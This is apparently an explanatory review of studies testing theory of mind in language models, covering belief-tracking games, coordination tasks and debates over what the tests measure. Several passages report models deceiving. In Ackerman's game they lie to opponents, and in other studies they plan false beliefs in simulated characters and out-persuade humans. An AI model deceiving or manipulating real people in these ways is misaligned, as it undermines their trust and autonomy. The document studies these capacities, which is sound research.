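In the word game Decrypto, one player gives hints about a code that a teammate should understand but an eavesdropper should not, so the player needs to consider what each of them knows. The teammate knows the secret words behind the hints, while the eavesdropper must guess them from earlier rounds. Lupu, Willi and Foerster tested language models on the game in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025). The models played worse than both people and simple programs that compare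 the meanings of words. In versions of classic psychology experiments set within the game, the reasoning models of the time did worse than older models.

### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) turns the unexpected-transfer task into a team game. The model and player B form a team against players C and D. The model reads who entered or left a room and what they moved, then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the model can ask another player what is in the container, tell another player what is in it, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point.

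If B has missed a change and will have to answer, the model should tell B. If B already has the right answer, it should pass. The game also tests whether the model recognises gaps in its own knowledge:

> C puts an apple in the box. You leave the room, and B, C and D stay behind. You will have to name what is in the box.

The intended action is to ask B, because someone could have moved the apple. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 kinds of scenario, ten times each, and also tested ten people recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment. The people did well on every part of the game.

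When models had to act without writing out their reasoning, the most recent ones matched humans at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising what they themselves might have missed. Ackerman also reports that models older than GPT-5 failed every part of the game. However, a table in the same paper shows that GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 90% on judging whether its teammate knew the answer.

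The scoring makes the apple scenario ambiguous, because a model could pass while knowing that it might be wrong. Asking B guarantees a correct answer, worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Passing is worth *p* points on average, where *p* is the probability that the apple is still in the box, so passing is the better choice if the model thinks the apple has probably stayed there.

A control experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When Ackerman asked six models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held, they answered correctly only 61.5% of the time on average. They averaged 95% when asked the same question about their teammate, and they correctly named the content of the teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time.

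Those near-perfect answers did not always lead to the right action. A largely overlapping group of models averaged only 64% when they had to tell a teammate the answer if the teammate's belief was false and pass if it was true. They tended to tell the teammate even when it was unnecessary. A model that always did so would be wrong only when the teammate's belief was true, so the score is better evidence that models failed to hold back than that they failed to recognise false beliefs.

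When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, the score rose to 97%. Given this list, these models could choose the right action, but the weakest models mostly did not improve. Models can produce a similar list by reasoning in writing. When allowed to do so, the best models performed almost perfectly, and some also matched people at recognising their own ignorance.

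### Choosing the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether two copies of a model could coordinate without communicating. Each copy plays a character with a profession, and both have to choose the same word from a list of four. A tailor and a surgeon might see "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The copies need to find a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

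The intended word depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Intended word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

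Each player also knows what the other player knows about them. The researchers tested 14 models on ten such pairs of professions, using three prompts for each condition. Two players choosing at random would both pick the intended word once in 16 games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most models chose the intended word in only 20–30% of games, usually because that player failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew, most models nearly always failed, and even Gemini struggled, unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew.

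The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the models' written reasoning. Models often misstated what their partner knew, or assumed that a word linked to their own profession would be obvious to everyone. But in many failed games, the model correctly described in its reasoning what both players knew, and still chose a different word than its partner did.

"Bicycle" is also a debatable answer. If two players both chose "stitches" because it seemed related to most of the other words, they would win the game, but the researchers would not count this as the intended result. Rocca and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how often people would choose "bicycle". The results are more informative for one-sided knowledge, where there is a stronger reason to choose the intended word.

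### Planning what someone will believe

A more direct test is to give a model a belief and have it create that belief in someone else. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, adapted ExploreToM, the program that generates stories and tracks their characters' beliefs, for this purpose. One goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that a laptop is in the break room, while it is really in reception. A model can achieve this in three steps:

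1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

The model can't tell Olivia anything and can only control what she sees. The researchers gave six models 600 tasks, some with several goals or with beliefs about beliefs. For each task, they also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arise, and asked the models about it. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, and its percentages were calculated from the published counts and differences. In both columns, a task counts as a success only if the model got all of it right.

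| Participant | Answered all the questions correctly | Created all the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Gemini scored highest on the questions but well below GPT-5 on the actions, so the question scores alone would have been a poor way to rank the models on actions. GPT-5's answers were also a poor guide to which tasks it would complete. It failed the questions on 102 tasks, the actions on 90, and both on 28. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, we would expect it to fail both on about 21.

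GPT-5 was the only model that did better than people, but the comparison has limits. The 40 participants each did 15 tasks and first had to pass two practice tasks. The models used text, while the participants dragged pictures of people and objects between rooms, because people in a pilot study had done unexpectedly badly with text. People's performance also varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

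People and models were both better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging for safety, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for most of the other models. The characters in the task go wherever the model sends them and never become suspicious, which makes them easier to deceive than a real person.

### Persuading and deceiving people

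A low score on a belief test would be reassuring if a model needed a good understanding of people's beliefs to persuade them. Moore and colleagues tested whether models need this understanding in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (February 2026). Models and people tried to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by choosing which information to reveal. The best choice depended on what the target already knew and wanted.

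Models were good at persuading a program that drew only rational conclusions if they were told what information and goals it had. When they had to find this out for themselves, they did worse than chance, while people did moderately well. But when the targets were human, models were more persuasive than human persuaders, whether or not they were told what the targets knew and wanted. The models may have succeeded through rhetoric instead of by working out what each person needed to hear.

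A model that does poorly on a belief test may therefore still be good at persuasion. Doing well on the test also doesn't show that a model can plan a deception, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer questions about false beliefs that it usually failed to create.

Whether a model would deceive someone is a separate question from whether it can. In Ackerman's game, where the rules allow lying, models that wrote out their reasoning lied to opponents more often and chose better moments to lie. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman suggests may be due to training that shapes a model's character. Models could lie less in this way without losing any ability to deceive.

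Ackerman's control experiment also separates knowing what an opponent believes from using that knowledge to deceive. Capable models that acted without written reasoning scored 15% on strategic deception, which required lying to an opponent who had the right answer and passing when the opponent was already wrong. Giving the models a list of what every player knew or believed raised the score only to 29%. Most of the failures must therefore have had a cause other than ignorance of the opponent's beliefs, such as not considering a lie or being unwilling to tell one.

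## What would show that a model has a theory of mind?

Researchers disagree about what would show that a model has a theory of mind, partly because they mean different things by the term. Some think it is enough for a model to give the answers people give. Others want evidence that it reaches those answers the way people do, or at least that it has one consistent account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. GPT-4o did well on a simple test of this kind in November 2024 and failed a stricter one, but nobody has checked whether people would pass the stricter one.

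### Kosinski's dilemma

When davinci-003 passed most of Kosinski's first tasks in 2023, he said psychologists could either accept that the tests were valid and concede that models have a theory of mind, or deny that models have one, which would require re-examining tests they had used on people for decades. According to Ullman, Kosinski himself took the first option.

By 2024 Kosinski was more guarded, but he still rejected the idea that a machine can't understand minds because it only follows instructions. He imagined a perfect replica of a brain in which every neuron is a room where a clerk follows written rules. No clerk understands anyone's beliefs, yet Kosinski thought the whole replica should count as having a theory of mind. He concluded that the ability must appear somewhere between one neuron and a full brain, and left readers to decide whether current models had reached that point.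 The thought experiment is a reply to people who think no machine could have a theory of mind, but a particular model could still have passed the tests by a shortcut.

Ullman, who belongs to the second group, rejected the choice altogether. In his view, a test can be valid for children and not for machines, because we judge minds by both their behaviour and how they produce it. We can ignore a recording that wishes us a nice day when a motion detector triggers it, but it is rude to ignore a person who says the same thing. A child has also received far less input than a language model and probably has a different internal structure.

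Hu and colleagues imagined a robot programmed only to pass the mirror test. Because the robot passes in a way that people don't, its success implies neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is worthless for people. The dilemma wrongly assumes that one of these must follow.

Probability makes the same point. Passing a test changes the odds that someone has a theory of mind as follows:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | theory of mind) / P(pass | no theory of mind)

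Suppose 90% of children with a theory of mind pass a false-belief task, and 5% of those without one do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a child has a theory of mind by 18. Suppose models with a theory of mind also pass 90% of the time, but models without one pass 80% of the time because they have read thousands of similar stories. A pass then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same score can be strong evidence about a child and almost none about a model. Ullman also recommended starting from low odds that a model has a theory of mind, since people readily see minds where there are none.

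A sceptic of this kind could dismiss every success by suggesting a pattern that nobody has found yet. But Ullman believed that machines could have a theory of mind in principle, and he pointed to existing programs that try to capture it. Evidence about how a model works might therefore persuade him, even if more stories of the same kind would not.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) challenged Kosinski in a letter to the journal that had published his study. They drew on Morgan's Canon, a principle from animal research that behaviour should be explained by simpler psychological abilities where possible. They conceded that the principle may lack justification, but thought that overlooking explanations based on learned associations was also a mistake. They credited Kosinski with ruling out some simple rules as explanations, and wanted researchers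 to test further alternatives and build a case from several kinds of evidence.

It is harder to test whether correct answers come from association rather than theory of mind in a language model than in a chimpanzee. A base model learns everything it knows, including grammar, by predicting words from other words. The fact that it learned to answer false-belief questions this way is little evidence of whether it memorized familiar story endings or learned to work out what someone believes.

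### What the task measures in people

The second half of the dilemma is more plausible than it may sound, because some psychologists doubted the false-belief task long before language models could pass it. They questioned its construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bloom and German argued in 2000 that passing the task requires other abilities besides a theory of mind, and that a theory of mind involves more than the task tests.

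For the first point, they cited tasks that three-year-olds fail even though nobody in them has a false belief. In the screens task, a child sees a marble go into a box, and a screen then hides the box and a basket. In front of the screen, an adult puts a marble in a replica box and moves it to a replica basket. Three-year-olds can't correctly report where the marble behind the screen is. They also fail when asked what an outdated photograph shows. Their trouble with the Sally task may therefore come from having to set aside what they see or know, rather than from anything special about beliefs. Older autistic children pass the photograph and screens tasks but fail the false-belief task. This pattern is better evidence of a specific difficulty with beliefs.

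For the second point, Bloom and German described a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds needed a parent's help to reach a toy on a high shelf. The children were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had not seen where it went. They seem to have adjusted to what the parent knew years before they could have passed the Maxi task.

Later evidence supports the first argument. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues found that younger children were as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task that didn't require them to overcome the "curse of knowledge". The curse of knowledge is the tendency for what we know to distort our judgments about what others know or believe.

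Bloom and German nevertheless thought that passing was informative, and that it would be a major finding if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. This is true of test-takers who find the task's other demands hard and have never read about it. A language model can easily follow a short story and was probably trained on many like it, so passing is weaker evidence that it has a theory of mind. Failure can also be misleading. GPT-4, for example, failed some questions because it was overly cautious about committing to an answer, even though it had inferred what the speaker knew.

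### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in what it means to "have" a theory of mind. Suppose people observe an action *A* and infer a mental state *M* by some computation *f*, while a model infers *M*′ by a computation *f*′. Saying that the model has a theory of mind could then mean any of the following:

1. It gives the same answers as people (*M*′ = *M*).
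2. It also computes them in the same way (*f*′ = *f*).
3. That shared computation is also theory-like: it contains a model of how mental states cause actions, and runs that model in reverse to explain an action.

A program that looks up products in a table can match people's answers to multiplication problems without multiplying.

We can resolve part of the dispute about GPT-4 by separating the claim that it answers as people do from the claim that it reaches its answers in the same way. Kosinski's results support the first claim for the stories he used, while Ullman's altered stories and those of Shapira and colleagues bear mainly on the second. Both sets of results can be right, because a model can match people on standard stories and still reach its answers differently.

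Researchers who accept the distinction can still disagree about whether people would also fail the altered stories, which is a question about the answers people give. The second claim has a deeper problem, because psychologists don't agree on what *f* is. People might reason from a theory of how minds work, imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states more directly from what they see. Even if psychologists agreed, researchers would have to decide what counts as the same computation in a brain and in a language model.

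*Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, a Chinese review by Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), concludes that models perform similarly to people but differ fundamentally in their internal processes. It bases this on differences in neural basis and development. Any computer program would differ from people in those respects, however well it reasoned about beliefs, so this kind of comparison can easily settle the question in advance.

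Hu and colleagues favour studying computations, but a test can fail to measure theory of mind under either definition. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model asked where Anne will look may answer "kitchen" only because forks are usually in kitchens. Written stories can also mislead in ways that puppet shows don't. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may wonder why the writer included that detail and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list such extra demands, add controls for them, and measure people's performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

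*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that researchers start with an explicit account of the ability and its parts, then specify which patterns of success and failure the ability would produce when they make a task harder or disable part of a system. A collection of tasks that merely seem related to the ability doesn't provide these predictions.

### Two worlds with the same logic

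In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) take the word "theory" literally, as a model of how mental states cause behaviour, and derive three requirements from it. The theory should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract, working the same way in different settings. It should also be consistent, so that the mental states it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action. A theory that met these requirements would count as a theory of mind even if it differed from the human one.

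They wrote two sets of scenarios with the same structure:

| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Near option | a box beside the character | a film that starts in 5 minutes |
| Far option | a basket about 50 steps away | a film that starts in 90 minutes |
| What each option may hold | apples, oranges or both | action, romance or both |
| What the character can't check | what is in the containers | the films' genres |

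The character has a belief about each option and likes at least one of the two fruits or genres. Each world has 243 scenarios because there are nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents. GPT-4o had to predict which option the character would choose.

In both worlds, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a program that combined beliefs, desires and costs than with versions that left something out. This is evidence of coherence, but the task was easy. Walking to the basket makes sense only if the character thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that because it sometimes correctly predicted that the character would walk to the basket.

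To test abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers to the matching questions in the other. They also had it work backwards from an action to a belief, a desire or both. A perfectly abstract theory would give correlations close to 1:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
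| The belief | 0.78 |
| The desire | 0.18 |
| The belief and the desire together | 0.39 |

Belief inferences carried over much better than inferences about desires and actions, so the study's broad negative conclusion rests more on those two than on beliefs, which the classic tests measure.

For consistency, they compared GPT-4o's inferences with those that its own predictions implied. By Bayes' rule,

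P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

If GPT-4o predicts that a man who dislikes oranges will cross the room only when he thinks the box holds only oranges, it should infer that belief when it learns that he crossed the room. A more lenient measure required only that GPT-4o predict the action it had been asked to explain when given the belief or desire it had inferred. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both measures in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than the shortfall supports.

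The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would pass, and the two worlds may not be as equivalent as its design assumes. A man who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but a man who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance film. If any romance spoils a film for him, he will wait for a pure action film but not for a mixed one. Someone who predicted both men's choices perfectly would then give answers that correlate at only 0.41 across the two worlds, lower than GPT-4o's 0.48. A handful of cases determine the correlation because nearly all the other answers are the same in both worlds.

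The consistency test avoids this problem by staying within one world, but people might not pass it either. The results also come from a single model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect similar results from other models, but running their test on both people and a model from 2026 would be much more informative.

### Looking for a human mistake

A model's mistakes may reveal more than its successes about whether it computes answers as people do. In a workshop paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot looked for the curse of knowledge.

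The task came from a 2007 study by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. Alice puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and goes out. Her sister moves it to another container and then rearranges all four. Participants estimate the percentage chance that Alice will look first in each container. Some participants learn only that the violin is in "another container", while others learn which one. Alice believes the same thing either way, so this knowledge should not change their answers.

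When people knew the violin's true location, they raised their estimate of the chance that Alice would look there by 11 percentage points, and by a further 15 when that container now stood where the blue one had been. GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every condition and showed no bias. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when it wasn't told where the violin was and about 77% when it was, the opposite of the human pattern. GPT-4o mini spread its percentages over the places where the violin might be, as if the question were where the violin was rather than where Alice would look.

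GPT-5's result is evidence that it doesn't compute beliefs as people do, but hardly evidence that it can't compute them. GPT-5 may also have already known the task, since about half of its reasoning traces cited research findings when Yongsatianchot had it predict how people would answer. It predicted that people would give the blue container 80–85%, but the actual figures were 59–71%.

A larger study shows that models can let their knowledge leak when they speak as a character. In one of the 480 scenes that Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a character who can hear them but doesn't know the language, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses:

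leak = share of replies that use the scene's own fact − share that use the twin's fact

Across 11 open models, the leak was 67 points for speech that the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked separately, most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive. In another test of four models, changing the hidden fact shifted the character's choice of where to search by 49 to 63 points.

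Most of the proprietary models rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol's leak, for example, was at most 1 point in the main tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when it had only a list of the character's languages, but 3 points with more reasoning. Formatting strongly affected some models. Rearranging the scene data raised Gemma 4 31B's leak for unheard speech from 0 to 62 points, although what the character knew had not changed.

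Zhang did not test people on these scenes, and the models' errors only loosely resemble the human bias. Birch and Bloom's participants misjudged what Alice would do, while most of Zhang's models judged the character's knowledge correctly and then spoke as if they hadn't. The models' sensitivity to formatting is more informative, because a single theory of what others know should give the same result whatever the format of the data.

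### What would change each side's mind

The evidence that should persuade a sceptic, or make a supporter give up, depends on which claim they are arguing about:

| Claim about a model | What should persuade a sceptic | What should make a supporter give it up |
|---|---|---|
| It gives people's answers | People and the model take the same new stories, and altered details lower their scores by similar amounts | People succeed where the model fails, even when the text spells out the physical facts |
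| It computes them as people do | It makes people's mistakes under the same conditions, without having read about them | Its errors follow a rule that people don't use |
| It has a consistent theory of minds | Its predictions and inferences fit together and carry over to unfamiliar settings | Its answers change with the subject or layout when beliefs, desires and costs stay the same |

To convince a sceptic like Ullman, the last row would also need evidence from the model's internals. Researchers would have to find where the model represents each character's beliefs, change that representation for one character, and show that only the predictions about that character change. A supporter should worry if a short rule predicts the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Two such rules accounted for all eight of GPT-3.5's errors on Ullman's stories, so attributing beliefs about Sam and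 John to the model would not have helped explain those errors.

*Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) expresses doubt that standardised tests reveal a theory of mind, but describes sweeping rebuttals as unfair to models not designed for these tasks. It notes that some aspects of theory of mind in children can emerge from learning language.

### When a pattern becomes a mechanism

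A rule can move from a shallow pattern towards a general mechanism by small steps. "Name the first place" is plainly shallow. "Name the first place if Maxi was out during the move" also handles the true-belief control. With exceptions for phone calls, glass boxes and objects in plain view, the rule becomes "name the place where the chocolate would be according to Maxi's information". If it also works for each character separately, allows for unreliable informants, and combines with Maxi's desires to predict his actions, it's hard to say what tracking his beliefs would add.

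A model that relied on a long list of exceptions could give the same answers as one that used a general rule on every story tried so far. The two would differ on new combinations, such as an unreliable phone call about a glass box, because the rule would still apply to cases missing from the list.

A mechanism can also be general without being specific to minds. The attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 14B respond to outdated photographs and Python lists as well as beliefs, so they are general but not specific to minds. Some autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief task, which suggests that people have a more specialised mechanism.

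The definition of theory of mind doesn't require components that deal only with beliefs. A model could attribute beliefs using components that also track what photographs show, though it would still have to use them to work out what each person could know, which tracking a photograph never requires.
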